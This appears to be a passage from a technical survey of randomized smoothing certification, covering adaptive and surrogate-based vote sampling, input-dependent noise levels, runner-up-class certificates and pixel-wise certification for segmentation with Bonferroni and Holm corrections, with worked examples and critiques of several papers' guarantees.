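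This cap matters even more for certified accuracy at a fixed radius. According to Seferis and colleagues, if p_A were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the accuracy lost would be at most z/√n, or 1.9 percentage points with 26,000 votes. But *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) certified 13.4% of ImageNet images at radius 3.5σ with 67,400 votes per image and none with 26,000, because the cap for 26,000 votes is 3.46σ.

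### A different number of votes for each input

Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving stable inputs more votes. The user chooses a full sample size, such as 100,000, and a limit U on how much radius may be lost by using fewer. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Before seeing any inputs, compute for each p on a fine grid the radius that 100,000 votes would give if exactly a share p of them went to ĉ_A. Find the smallest sample whose radius, at the same share, is at most U lower.
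2. For a new input, draw 1,000 pilot votes and compute a two-sided confidence interval for p_A.
3. Look up the sample sizes for both ends of the interval and take the larger one.
4. Draw the remaining votes and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from all of them, including the pilot votes.

Suppose σ = 1, U = 0.05 and 950 of the 1,000 pilot votes are for ĉ_A. The interval's upper end is then about 0.970, and the algorithm requires about 10,800 votes. If all 1,000 pilot votes are for ĉ_A, the upper end is 1 and the algorithm requires about 82,000. It draws no further votes if the full sample would give a radius below U at both ends of the interval.

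On 500 ImageNet images with σ = 1 and U = 0.05, this reduced the total time from 962 minutes to 250. The table compares it with giving every image about the same average number of votes:

| | Input-specific votes | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Average votes | 25,987 | 26,000 |
| Average certified radius | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| Largest loss of radius | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0 | 40.6% | 41.0% |
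| Certified accuracy at radius 3.5 | 13.4% | 0% |

The method gives up a few images with small radii to keep those with large radii. Chen and colleagues also aimed for the radius that 500,000 votes would give. Using about 104,000 votes on average, they certified 13.4% of images at radius 4.0, a radius that no sample of 100,000 votes can certify.

The limit U is a heuristic for planning the sample, because the calculation assumes that the observed share of votes equals p_A at both sample sizes, while real shares vary. For the input with p_A = 0.95, 10,800 votes typically give a radius of 1.58, compared with 1.62 for 100,000 votes. This loss is within the limit, but the radius from 10,800 votes has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so it falls more than 0.05 short in roughly a third of runs. In every setting, the largest loss that Chen and colleagues report is exactly the chosen limit, either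 0.05 or 0.10. Two independent sets of random votes would not give such round figures, so the researchers probably computed these losses from the formula.

Missing the limit only makes a radius smaller than planned. A separate flaw affects the type I error. The pilot votes determine the sample size and then count again in the final bound, but the Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes a sample size that does not depend on the votes being counted. Leaving the pilot votes out of the final count would restore the guarantee but require 1,000 extra votes per image. Stopping a confidence sequence once the interval for the radius is narrow enough avoids both problems.

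### Confidence bounds on imaginary votes

*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second network to predict the votes. Given the clean image, this surrogate estimates the share of 100,000 noisy copies that the base classifier would assign to each class. The algorithm multiplies the predicted share by 100,000 and puts the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a real count. It also draws 100 real votes to check that the surrogate has the right top class.

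This made certification on CIFAR-10 nearly 600 times faster. Collecting the vote counts for training took 180–190 hours, and training the largest surrogate took another 70 minutes. However, the error comes from the surrogate's predictions, and the confidence bound allows only for random variation, as if the predicted votes had been sampled. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate can overestimate the radius.

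A later comparison suggests that this happens often. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that, for noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.5, the 2024 surrogate certified 30.4% of images at radius 1.0, while direct sampling certified 21.8%. With 100,000 votes, direct sampling typically fails to certify a qualifying image at this radius only if its p_A is less than 0.002 above the threshold of 0.977. If both methods used the same network, most of the extra 8.6 percentage points probably come from overestimated radii.

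Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method this 2026 paper proposes, replaces the votes with a formula and needs no surrogate. It runs the network on the clean image and uses the network's derivatives to approximate how noise would change its output scores, which gives a Gaussian distribution for the scores. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The method draws 100,000 such sets, counts how often ĉ_A has the highest probability, and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound from that count.

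The reported time per image fell from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, it fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 for one CIFAR-10 network. But the radii contradict those from direct sampling. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5:

| Radius | Direct sampling, trained without noise | Direct sampling, trained with noise | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, trained without noise |
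|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 63.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 41.4% | 81.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 21.8% | 75.2% |

For a network trained without noise, the real votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.5 on fewer than 1% of images, but the new method certifies that radius on 81%. Both results could be right only if p_A were within about 0.004 of the threshold on nearly all the other images, which is not credible. The method also certified slightly fewer images when the network had been trained with noise, although such training makes the real votes much more consistent.

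The paper's theorem does not rule out such errors, because it limits only the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the Gaussian model of the scores, and only when the scores vary little. It does not limit the error from approximating the network by its derivatives or prove that the final bound stays below p_A. The resulting radii do not hold for the smoothed classifier, so the reported speedups are not evidence of faster certification.

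### Correcting a surrogate's predictions

*RRISE* (2026) also trains a surrogate on vote counts, but then measures how much it overestimates. It starts from a copy of the base classifier and retrains only the final layer to predict the shares of votes. A step called conformal calibration then finds a correction δ from held-out images:

1. For each calibration image, record the surrogate's top class and its predicted probability q.
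2. Draw real votes from the base classifier and compute a lower confidence bound L for the same class.
3. Compute the excess q − L.
4. Choose δ so that the excess is at most δ on a share of about 1 − γ of the calibration images.

A new image then gets the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ) from one run of the surrogate. With 999 calibration images and γ = 0.01, δ is the 990th smallest excess. If δ is 0.02, an image with q = 0.97 gets a radius of 1.645σ. Subtracting a fixed δ also caps the radius, because q never exceeds 1. The cap is 2.05σ in this example, and certifying 3σ would require a δ below 0.00135.

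The guarantee is that q − δ exceeds p_A with probability at most β + γ, where β is the allowed error of the bounds in step 2. In the main experiments, this total is 25%, or 250 times the usual α of 0.001. The paper applies the same 25% to direct sampling with 10,000 votes, so the two methods have the same nominal error level. At radius 0, the certified accuracies are close:

| Dataset | Direct sampling | RRISE |
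|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.8% | 33.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.0% | 27.4% |

This is weak evidence for large radii, since certified accuracy at radius 0 only requires the predicted class to be correct and its bound to exceed 1/2. The other radii evaluated are at most 0.875σ. The paper also notes that a stricter error level increases δ and can shrink the radii.

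Calibration does not make up for a poor surrogate. When *RRISE* applied the same correction to a surrogate trained as in Accelerated Smoothing, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 17.8%.

Setting up the surrogate requires drawing 10,000 votes for each training image, which takes 500 million runs of the base classifier for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a billion for Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate makes up for these runs after about 50,000 new images if the alternative is drawing 10,000 votes for each. The paper puts the break-even point at about 210,000 and 180,000 images against two methods that adapt the sample size. But those methods averaged 5,883 and 7,281 votes per image, and with these averages the paper's own formula gives about 85,000 and 69,000 images.

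### Guarantees for each input or on average

CERTIFY limits the chance of error separately for every input, while the guarantee in *RRISE* is marginal, meaning that it limits the chance of error on average over inputs. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures, 9,500 by day and 500 at night, and the allowed error is 5%. With a guarantee for each input, the expected number of night pictures with unsupported radii is at most 25. With a marginal guarantee, all 500 could have unsupported radii if none of the daytime pictures did, because 500 is 5% of 10,000.

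CERTIFY's errors come from unlucky noise, so a second run on the same image will usually not repeat them. A surrogate, however, always gives the same output for the same image, so if it overestimates the radius of a night picture, it will do so on every run.

Marginal guarantees also require new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration images, and images altered by an attacker do not. CERTIFY's guarantee holds at any image the system receives, including an altered one, so if its radius is at least as large as the alteration, the original image has the same smoothed prediction. The calibration in *RRISE* does not provide this guarantee for altered images, and an attacker could search for images on which the surrogate is overconfident.

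The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues are also marginal but do allow for attacks. Only the original image has to resemble the calibration images. The method achieves this by applying the smoothing theorem to the proxy's error rate. In its simplest version, it measures how often the proxy wrongly approves noisy calibration images and requires this share to be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

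For α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7%. The theorem then ensures that no perturbation up to 0.14 can raise the average error above 5%. The limit falls quickly as the radius grows. At r = σ, the share must be below 0.41%, which takes at least about 250 calibration images even if the proxy makes no errors on them. At r = 2σ, it takes at least about 7,500.

On ImageNet at r = 0.14, 56.1% of images passed the proxy alone, compared with 70.1% for randomized smoothing with 1,950 certification votes. With the proxy, certification takes one run of the network and choosing the label takes another 50, so the total falls from 2,000 runs per image to 51. Running the full certificate on images that fail the proxy raises the pass rate to 72.4%, but then the average is 829 runs per image.

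The 5% limit applies to all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 56.1% of inputs, perturbations could have changed up to 8.9% of the approved predictions. The measured error was 2.3% of all inputs.

### Speeding up a test at one radius

A smaller fixed sample also speeds up a yes-or-no answer, as long as its cap is above r. Seferis and colleagues suggest using their formula to decide when further votes are pointless. If 950 of 1,000 votes go to ĉ_A, the certified radius is 1.44σ and the predicted limit is 1.645σ, so more votes are unlikely to certify 2σ. Drawing more votes after this check would require the usual correction to α.

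Input-specific sampling is poorly suited to testing a fixed radius because it draws the most votes for the inputs that are easiest to certify. If all 1,000 pilot votes agree, certifying r = σ takes no further votes, but the method draws about 81,000 more to measure the largest certified radius.

The surrogate in *RRISE* takes one run whether the user needs a radius or a yes-or-no answer, so fixing r doesn't reduce its computation. It also saves less when it replaces an adaptive test that already needs few votes. Compared with a test that averages 2,000 votes per image, it would make up for the computation used to set it up on CIFAR-10 only after about 250,000 images.

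Proxy certificates give only a yes-or-no answer at the radius chosen for calibration, so testing another radius requires a new calibration. The other methods return a radius that can be compared with any r.

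## What if the noise level or the certificate depends on the radius?

A user can test every radius with one set of votes because the noise does not depend on r and a single number, p_A, determines the population radius. A user who chooses the noise level to suit the radius needs new votes for each level, because changing the noise changes the classifier. One set of votes still covers every r when the certificate has no closed formula for the radius or uses a second probability. In the first case, finding the largest radius takes a numerical search, and in the second, it requires dividing α between the two probabilities.

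### Choosing the noise level for a target radius

The noise level σ is part of the definition of the smoothed classifier, so changing it changes the predictions as well as the radii. Votes at one noise level also provide almost no evidence about votes at another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and Gaussian noise in that many dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√3072, which is about 13.9 for σ = 0.25 and 27.7 for σ = 0.5. The noisy copies at these two levels therefore lie in separate thin shells around the image, and the base classifier may behave quite differently in each.

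Cohen and colleagues list the best of their noise levels for several radii on ImageNet:

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy at that radius | Accuracy without a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

They also give σ = 0.50 as the best noise level for radius 2.0. This is probably a misprint for σ = 1.00, because with 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, no input can get a radius above 1.91 at σ = 0.50.

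At radius 0.5, the classifier with σ = 1.0 could not have matched the 49%, because it is correct on only 44% of images even without a perturbation. At radius 3.0, the two lower noise levels are impractical because the threshold depends on r/σ. Certifying that radius takes at least 5,114 unanimous votes at σ = 1.0 but about 7 billion at σ = 0.5.

Fixing r in advance therefore has a benefit it lacked with a single noise level. Someone who only needs radius 0.5 can deploy the classifier with σ = 0.25, which is 23 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images than the one with σ = 1.0. If the goal is instead the largest radius for every input, no single σ is best.

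The simplest valid way to choose σ is to compare the noise levels on a separate set of images, fix the best one and deploy that classifier. Each new input can then be certified with the full α, because its votes were not used to choose σ. Comparing three levels on the input itself would require three sets of votes, each with an allowed error of α/3 under the union bound. The nesting argument for radii does not avoid this division of α, because a misleading sample at one noise level does not imply a misleading sample at another.

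The correction accounts for the sampling error, but the three radii still belong to three different classifiers. Suppose the system chooses σ separately for each input, and an image has a certified radius of 1.4 at σ = 1.0. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the system may choose σ = 0.25, and the certificate for σ = 1.0 does not cover the σ = 0.25 classifier's prediction.

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, raise a related objection to the common practice of plotting an envelope curve, which shows the highest certified accuracy that any of several noise levels achieved at each radius. The curve fairly summarizes what one could achieve by building a separate classifier for each radius, but it does not describe any single classifier.

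### Letting the noise level depend on the input

The smoothing theorem compares two Gaussian distributions of equal width, one around x and one around x + δ. A rule that uses little noise for inputs near a decision boundary and more for inputs far from one can give these two points different noise levels, and the worst case is then no longer a half-space. Several papers chose σ separately for each test image and applied the usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) argue in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that these certificates are not valid.

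The usual formula can fail badly, as a constructed example shows. Take a CIFAR-10 image x with σ = 0.5, and let the base classifier return c_A only for points more than 26.6 away from x. Noise at this level has a typical length of 27.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so about 99.9% of the noisy copies get c_A, and the formula gives a radius of about 1.5. Now suppose the rule assigns σ = 0.45 to a point right next to x. The noise there has a typical length of 24.9, and fewer than one noisy copy in a million gets c_A, so the smoothed prediction changes and the true radius is close to zero.

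Súkeník and colleagues derive the general worst case. If σ is smaller at the altered input, the region where the base classifier returns another class is a ball. If σ is larger there, it is everything outside a ball. They then compute how far the noise level may drop before certification becomes impossible at any distance. The table gives the lowest ratio of the noise level at the altered input to the one at x:

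| Dataset | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

On ImageNet, a drop of less than 1% in the noise level is enough to rule out a certificate. Even these limits are optimistic, because they apply to an altered input at distance zero. At larger distances, the two noise levels must be even closer.

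A valid certificate is possible if σ changes slowly enough. Súkeník and colleagues require the logarithm of σ to change by at most κ per unit of distance, so at distance R from x, the noise level lies between σe^(−κR) and σe^(κR). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough. The algorithm checks both at each radius in a dense grid and stops at the first radius where either check fails. Every check uses the same bound on p_A, so the search requires no further votes.

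They set κ to 0.01 or 0.02 and added more noise to an image the further it was from its 20 nearest training images. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this did better than constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mostly by making the drop in certified accuracy at the largest certifiable radius less sharp. At a base level of 0.5, it generally did worse. Numerical problems prevented them from using the method on ImageNet, where σ would be allowed to vary even less.

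### Combining several noise levels in one classifier

A system can use several noise levels safely if the rule for choosing among them is part of the classifier it certifies. Jeong and Shin describe a max-radius policy that does this. For each noise level σᵢ and class y, it computes the score σᵢΦ⁻¹(pᵢ(y)), where pᵢ(y) is the probability of class y under that noise, and returns the class with the highest score.

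A perturbation of length d can change any of these scores by at most d. The winning score may therefore fall by d while a rival's rises by d, so the winner is safe only up to half its lead:

R = ½ × (highest score − highest score of any other class at any noise level).

Suppose the same class wins at all three levels, with probabilities 0.99 at σ = 0.25, 0.97 at σ = 0.5 and 0.80 at σ = 1.0, and one other class gets all the remaining votes. The winner's scores are 0.58, 0.94 and 0.84. The other class's scores are the negatives of these, so its highest is −0.58. The certified radius is ½ × (0.94 + 0.58) = 0.76, although the classifier with σ = 0.5 alone would have a radius of 0.94. If a different class had won at σ = 1.0 with a probability of 0.6, its score there would be 0.25 and the radius would fall to about 0.34.

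These figures assume known probabilities. In practice, the policy needs votes at every noise level to compute a lower bound for the winner and upper bounds for its rivals, and all these bounds share α. Jeong and Shin prefer a cascade that often needs fewer votes. It starts with the largest σ and returns that classifier's answer if its top class has a probability above 0.5. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller σ.

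The cascade's certificate must also guarantee that no perturbation within the radius makes an earlier level return a different class. Suppose no class reaches 0.5 at σ = 1.0, where the strongest rival has a probability of 0.30, and the cascade stops at σ = 0.5 with p_A = 0.97. The second level alone would certify a radius of 0.94. But a perturbation of 0.52 might raise the rival above 0.5 at the first level, so the certified radius is only 0.52.

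On ImageNet, with 10,000 votes per level, Jeong and Shin report these certified accuracies before fine-tuning:

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Cascade of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 65.8% | 30.6% | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 52.2% | 25.8% | 42.4% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 23.6% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 12.6% | 14.6% |

The cascade is much better than σ = 1.0 alone at small radii, but compared with the best single level for each radius, it loses 19 percentage points at radius 0.5 and 12 at radius 1.0. This loss comes from covering all radii with one classifier, so a user with a fixed required radius can avoid it by using the best level for that radius. The cascade's small advantage at radius 2.0 cannot come from certifying at other noise levels, since only σ = 1.0 can certify that radius with 10,000 votes.

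For the cascade, Jeong and Shin suggest an allowed error of α at the first level, α/2 at the second and α/3 at the third. These add up to about 1.83α, so strictly guaranteeing a total error of at most α requires smaller shares, fixed before sampling.

### Certificates found by bisection

The lack of a closed formula is a much smaller problem when the noise distribution is fixed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* certifies safety filters that read text and an image together. The attacker may change up to d tokens (the units into which the model splits text) and alter the image by a distance of up to r. The method replaces some tokens at random, adds Gaussian noise to the image, and counts how often the filter gives the same answer.

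As in the ordinary proof, the worst-case region contains the points that are cheapest for the attacker, those whose probability under the altered input is lowest relative to the original. This ratio is now the product of a text ratio γ(z), for each possible noisy text z, and the usual Gaussian ratio for the image. The region contains every point where the product is at most some cutoff t. Its probability under the original input is

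F(t, r) = Σ P(z | original text) · Φ(u(z)), where u(z) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ(z)).

The sum runs over all noisy texts. The cutoff must make F equal to p_A, or in practice to its lower confidence bound L. The worst-case probability under the altered input is then

V(r) = Σ P(z | altered text) · Φ(u(z) − r/σ).

If the attacker doesn't change the text, γ is always 1 and V becomes the usual Φ(Φ⁻¹(L) − r/σ). Otherwise, V is a sum of several terms, and no formula gives the r at which it reaches the decision threshold. The method finds this r with two nested bisections, where the outer one picks a radius to test and the inner one finds the cutoff t for that radius.

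A small example shows the steps. Let the text be a single word with two possible values, which the noise keeps with probability 0.75 and swaps with probability 0.25. The attacker may swap the word and alter the image. With σ = 1, L = 0.95 and a decision threshold of 1/2, the first four rounds are:

| Range of radii | Radius tested | Cutoff t | Worst-case probability V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
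| 0 to 2 | 1 | 4.27 | 0.576 | Pass |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 3.95 | 0.418 | Fail |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 | 4.16 | 0.498 | Fail |
| 1 to 1.25 | 1.125 | 4.23 | 0.538 | Pass |

The search could stop here and return 1.125, or continue towards the exact answer of about 1.24. For an attack on the image alone, the radius would be 1.645. Swapping the word without changing the image leaves V at 0.85, which also passes. But together the two attacks can succeed with an image change well below 1.645, so separate certificates for text and image cannot simply be combined.

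The search relies on three monotonicity conditions:

- F increases with t, so exactly one cutoff fits each radius.
- V never increases with r, so if one radius fails, every larger one fails too.
- V never decreases when p_A increases, so using a lower bound L that is below p_A can only make the certificate more cautious.

Rounding must also not overstate the certified radius. The inner bisection ends with a narrow range for t, and the method uses the lower end, which makes the worst-case region slightly too small and V slightly too low. The outer bisection then returns the lower end of its range. With a starting range of 0.1 to 10, the outer bisection locates the radius to within 0.001 in 14 rounds.

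As with the ordinary certificate, the same bound L applies to every radius, so none of these steps requires new votes. In the experiments with a multimodal safety filter, the extra arithmetic took less than a second per input.

Even so, the full method took about 500 seconds per input with 10,000 samples, compared with 156 for an image-only certificate, because it covers several text budgets d. The text noise applies to a suffix whose length depends on the budget, so each budget probably needs its own votes, just as each σ does. A faster version samples with a single suffix length of eight tokens and takes 44 seconds, but it reduces the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 tokens to 1.23.

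Double-sampling smoothing, which Linyi Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, is another certificate that needs a numerical search. It runs the base classifier under a second noise distribution and uses the top class's probability under each distribution to rule out some worst-case classifiers. It solves a small optimisation problem for each candidate radius and uses bisection to find the largest radius that passes. The same two sets of votes can work for every radius, but α must be split between the two confidence statements.

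### Certificates that use the runner-up class

The runner-up's probability, p_B, brings a second unknown into the test even with only one noise distribution. The general form of the theorem from Cohen and colleagues gives the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.15, the certified radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) is 0.46σ, whereas a certificate based on p_A alone would abstain. If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

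To test a radius r, the algorithm now checks whether Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) is greater than 2r/σ, using a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B. If both bounds are correct, the certificate holds at every radius, so one set of votes is still enough. However, α must cover the chance that either bound fails. Many papers avoid the second bound by replacing p_B with 1 − p_A, its largest possible value, and Voráček mostly does the same.

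Researchers disagree on how to divide α among the bounds. Delattre and colleagues say that Voráček gives each bound α/2, and they argue that this is an error. They present a counterexample based on a multinomial distribution and conclude that a problem with c classes requires α/c per bound, which would be α/1000 on ImageNet.

However, α/2 is enough if a separate pilot sample picks ĉ_A and the upper bound comes from the highest count among the other classes. Let B be the true runner-up. The upper bound computed from B's count falls below p_B with probability at most α/2. The highest count among the other classes is at least B's count, so its bound is at least as high and can be too low only if B's is, regardless of the number of classes. Dividing by c would be necessary if the bounds for all classes had to be correct at once, which the certificate does not require. The argument depends on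 the pilot sample, so it does not cover the version in which Delattre and colleagues pick the leading class from the same votes they use for the bounds.

Their own remedy, the class partitioning method, reduces the number of bounds by merging unlikely classes:

1. Draw a pilot sample, and put the leading class and the runner-up in separate groups. Merge all other classes into a third group.
2. While the merged group has more pilot votes than the runner-up, move its largest class into a group of its own.
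3. Draw fresh votes and compute a lower bound for the leading class and an upper bound for every other group, each with an equal share of α.
4. Use the highest of the upper bounds in place of p_B.

For example, if the pilot counts are 60, 15, 10, 8, 4 and 3, the merged group starts with 25 votes. Moving the class with 10 votes into its own group leaves 15, which is no more than the runner-up has. There are then four groups, so each bound gets α/4. Delattre and colleagues usually obtained between three and five groups.

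The table compares the certified radii for two inputs, with 10,000 votes, 1,000 classes and α = 0.001. The first input has shares in proportion to the pilot counts above:

| Votes for ĉ_A and the runner-up | p_A alone | α/2 for each bound | Class partitioning | α/1000 for each bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 and 1,500 | 0.21σ | 0.60σ | 0.60σ | 0.58σ |
| 10,000 and 0 | 3.20σ | 3.17σ | 3.16σ | 2.99σ |

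For the first input, using the runner-up nearly triples the radius, and how α is divided hardly matters. For the second, using the runner-up doesn't increase the radius, and every division of α reduces it somewhat. This agrees with Delattre and colleagues' experiments, where using p_A alone did better at low noise levels and the two-probability certificate did better at high ones.

A user who fixes r can choose between the two certificates before sampling. For instance, the p_A certificate with 10,000 votes can certify a radius of 3.18σ, but none of the others can. At 0.5σ, the two-probability certificate can accept inputs like the first one, which the p_A certificate rejects. Someone who wants the largest radius must either use one certificate for all inputs or divide α again to try both.

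## Why does image segmentation fix the radius in advance?

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. An image from Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, has 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, so certifying it means making about 2.1 million claims that must all hold at once. The least stable pixel determines the largest radius at which they all hold, and that radius is often zero. Segmentation methods therefore usually fix the radius first and certify only the pixels that are stable within it.

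### One unstable pixel limits the whole image

In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider two direct ways to apply CERTIFY to segmentation. One treats the complete map of labels as a single class, so two noisy copies agree only if every pixel gets the same label in both. Suppose an image has 100 pixels that vary independently, and 99 of them keep their labels on 99% of noisy copies while the other does so on 95%. The whole map then stays the same on only 35% of copies, which is less than a majority, so CERTIFY abstains.

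The other way is to certify each pixel separately and report the smallest radius. If one pixel has a top-class probability of 0.55 and all the others have 0.999, the population radius of the image is 0.13σ instead of 3.09σ. If that one pixel has no majority class, the whole image gets no certificate. Nearly every image has such pixels, because noise easily changes the label where two objects meet.

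### SegCertify

Fischer and colleagues' own algorithm, SegCertify, leaves the unstable pixels out. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least 0.5, which sets the radius, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. As in CERTIFY, guess each pixel's class from n₀ noisy copies of the image and count the votes for it on n fresh copies.
2. For each pixel, compute the p-value of a binomial test whose null hypothesis is that the guess has a probability of at most τ.
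3. Apply a correction for the number of pixels. Return the guess where the test passes and abstain elsewhere.
4. Return the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which applies to every pixel that passed.

Each run of the model labels all the pixels, so one set of noisy images is enough for all the tests. With n₀ = 10 and n = 100, an image takes 110 runs.

For τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.674, so the radius is 0.25 × 0.674 ≈ 0.17 at σ = 0.25 and 0.33 × 0.674 ≈ 0.22 at σ = 0.33. Each radius limits the combined change to the whole image.

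The paper's proof shows only that the most probable class stays the same within this radius, although the theorem states that the thresholded model keeps returning that class. As with PREDICT, a perturbation within the radius can still cause an abstention, here by lowering that class's probability below τ. An attacker may therefore be able to make the model abstain on certified pixels, but not give them a different label.

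### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

If each of 2.1 million pixels is tested at α = 0.001, about 2,000 could pass wrongly. SegCertify keeps the probability of any false certificate in the image below α. The Bonferroni correction does this by certifying a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of pixels.

Holm's correction, from 1979, is never stricter. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on up to α, stopping at the first one that fails. The table shows five pixels with 100 votes each, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001:

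| Votes for the guess | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 0.000003 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Passes both |
| 92 | 0.000012 | 0.0002 | 0.00025 | Passes both |
| 91 | 0.000043 | 0.0002 | 0.00033 | Passes both |
| 89 | 0.00039 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | Passes Holm only |
| 88 | 0.00103 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Fails both |

To see why the looser limits are safe, suppose that m of the N pixels should not be certified. Before Holm's method certifies the first of them, it can have certified at most the N − m others, so the limit is still at most α/m. An error therefore requires at least one of these m pixels to have a p-value of at most α/m, which happens with probability at most m × α/m = α. The argument does not assume that the tests are independent, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) also notes. This matters because all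 the pixels share the same noisy images.

On a full Cityscapes image, a pixel needs 98 of 100 votes to pass at τ = 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction, compared with 89 for a single test. Holm's method lowers this to 97 once about 77% of the pixels have passed and to 96 once about 97% have, so its advantage is small. When Fischer and colleagues replaced Holm with Bonferroni at a single image scale, accuracy on Cityscapes fell by at most 0.2 percentage points and abstentions rose by at most 0.3 points. The difference was largest for a model that averages its outputs over several image sizes: accuracy fell by 1.3 points and abstentions rose by 1.7. Holm's correction takes only 0.1 seconds per image, so it is worth using even for a small gain if the radius is fixed.

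Allowing false certificates on up to one pixel in 1,000 helps much more. A simple version of the correction then multiplies the Bonferroni limit by about 2,100, so 94 votes are enough.

### Why pixels use up the allowed error but radii do not

The null hypotheses for different radii at one pixel are nested, so a false certificate at any radius requires the same unusually high count. Hypotheses at different pixels are not nested, and an unusually high count at one pixel can cause an error there while every other count is normal, so each pixel adds its own chance of error even though all pixels share the same noisy images. Testing 380 radii at each of 2.1 million pixels therefore requires dividing α by the number of pixels, 2.1 million, and not by the number of pixel-radius pairs, 797 million.

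The correction lowers the largest radius that a given number of votes can certify. With 300 unanimous votes, that radius is about 2σ for a single pixel but only 1.48σ (τ = 0.931) for a whole Cityscapes image. This agrees with an experiment by Fischer and colleagues, who used 300 votes and raised τ step by step. Accuracy declined gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed, because even pixels with unanimous votes could no longer pass.

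### A separate threshold for each pixel

With the Bonferroni correction, the radius does not have to be fixed in advance. If each pixel gets a lower confidence bound with an allowed error of α/N, all the bounds hold simultaneously at every radius. With 100 votes and σ = 0.25, a pixel of a Cityscapes image with unanimous votes gets a radius of 0.22, and one with 90 agreeing votes gets 0.08. SegCertify at τ = 0.75 would give the first pixel 0.17 and abstain on the second. The user can also report the largest radius at which, for example, 90% of the pixels are certified, and a few unstable pixels cannot reduce that radius to zero.

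In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) suggest combining such bounds with Holm's correction. They sort the outputs by their votes and give each the highest threshold that its test can pass. The output with the most votes gets a bound with allowed error α/N, the next gets α/(N − 1), and the one with the fewest gets the full α. They conclude that all these bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α and are at least as strong as SegCertify's.

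Holm's proof requires hypotheses that do not depend on the votes, so the first conclusion does not follow. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines a valid p-value as one that is at most c with probability at most c when the null hypothesis is true. If the votes determine the threshold, one can always find a threshold at which the p-value is just low enough.

A counterexample needs only two pixels, with top-class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6. When n is large, the first will practically always have more votes, so its bound has an allowed error of α/2 and the other's has α. If the two errors rarely coincide, the chance of at least one is close to 1.5α. The allowed errors add up to about 2.3α for five pixels and about 15α for a Cityscapes image. Running Holm's method at many values of τ on the same votes and then picking one causes the same problem.

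Separate thresholds are valid with Holm's correction if the user sets them before sampling, for example to demand a larger radius in the centre of the image than at the edges. α/N is the safe choice for finding each pixel's largest radius from the votes.

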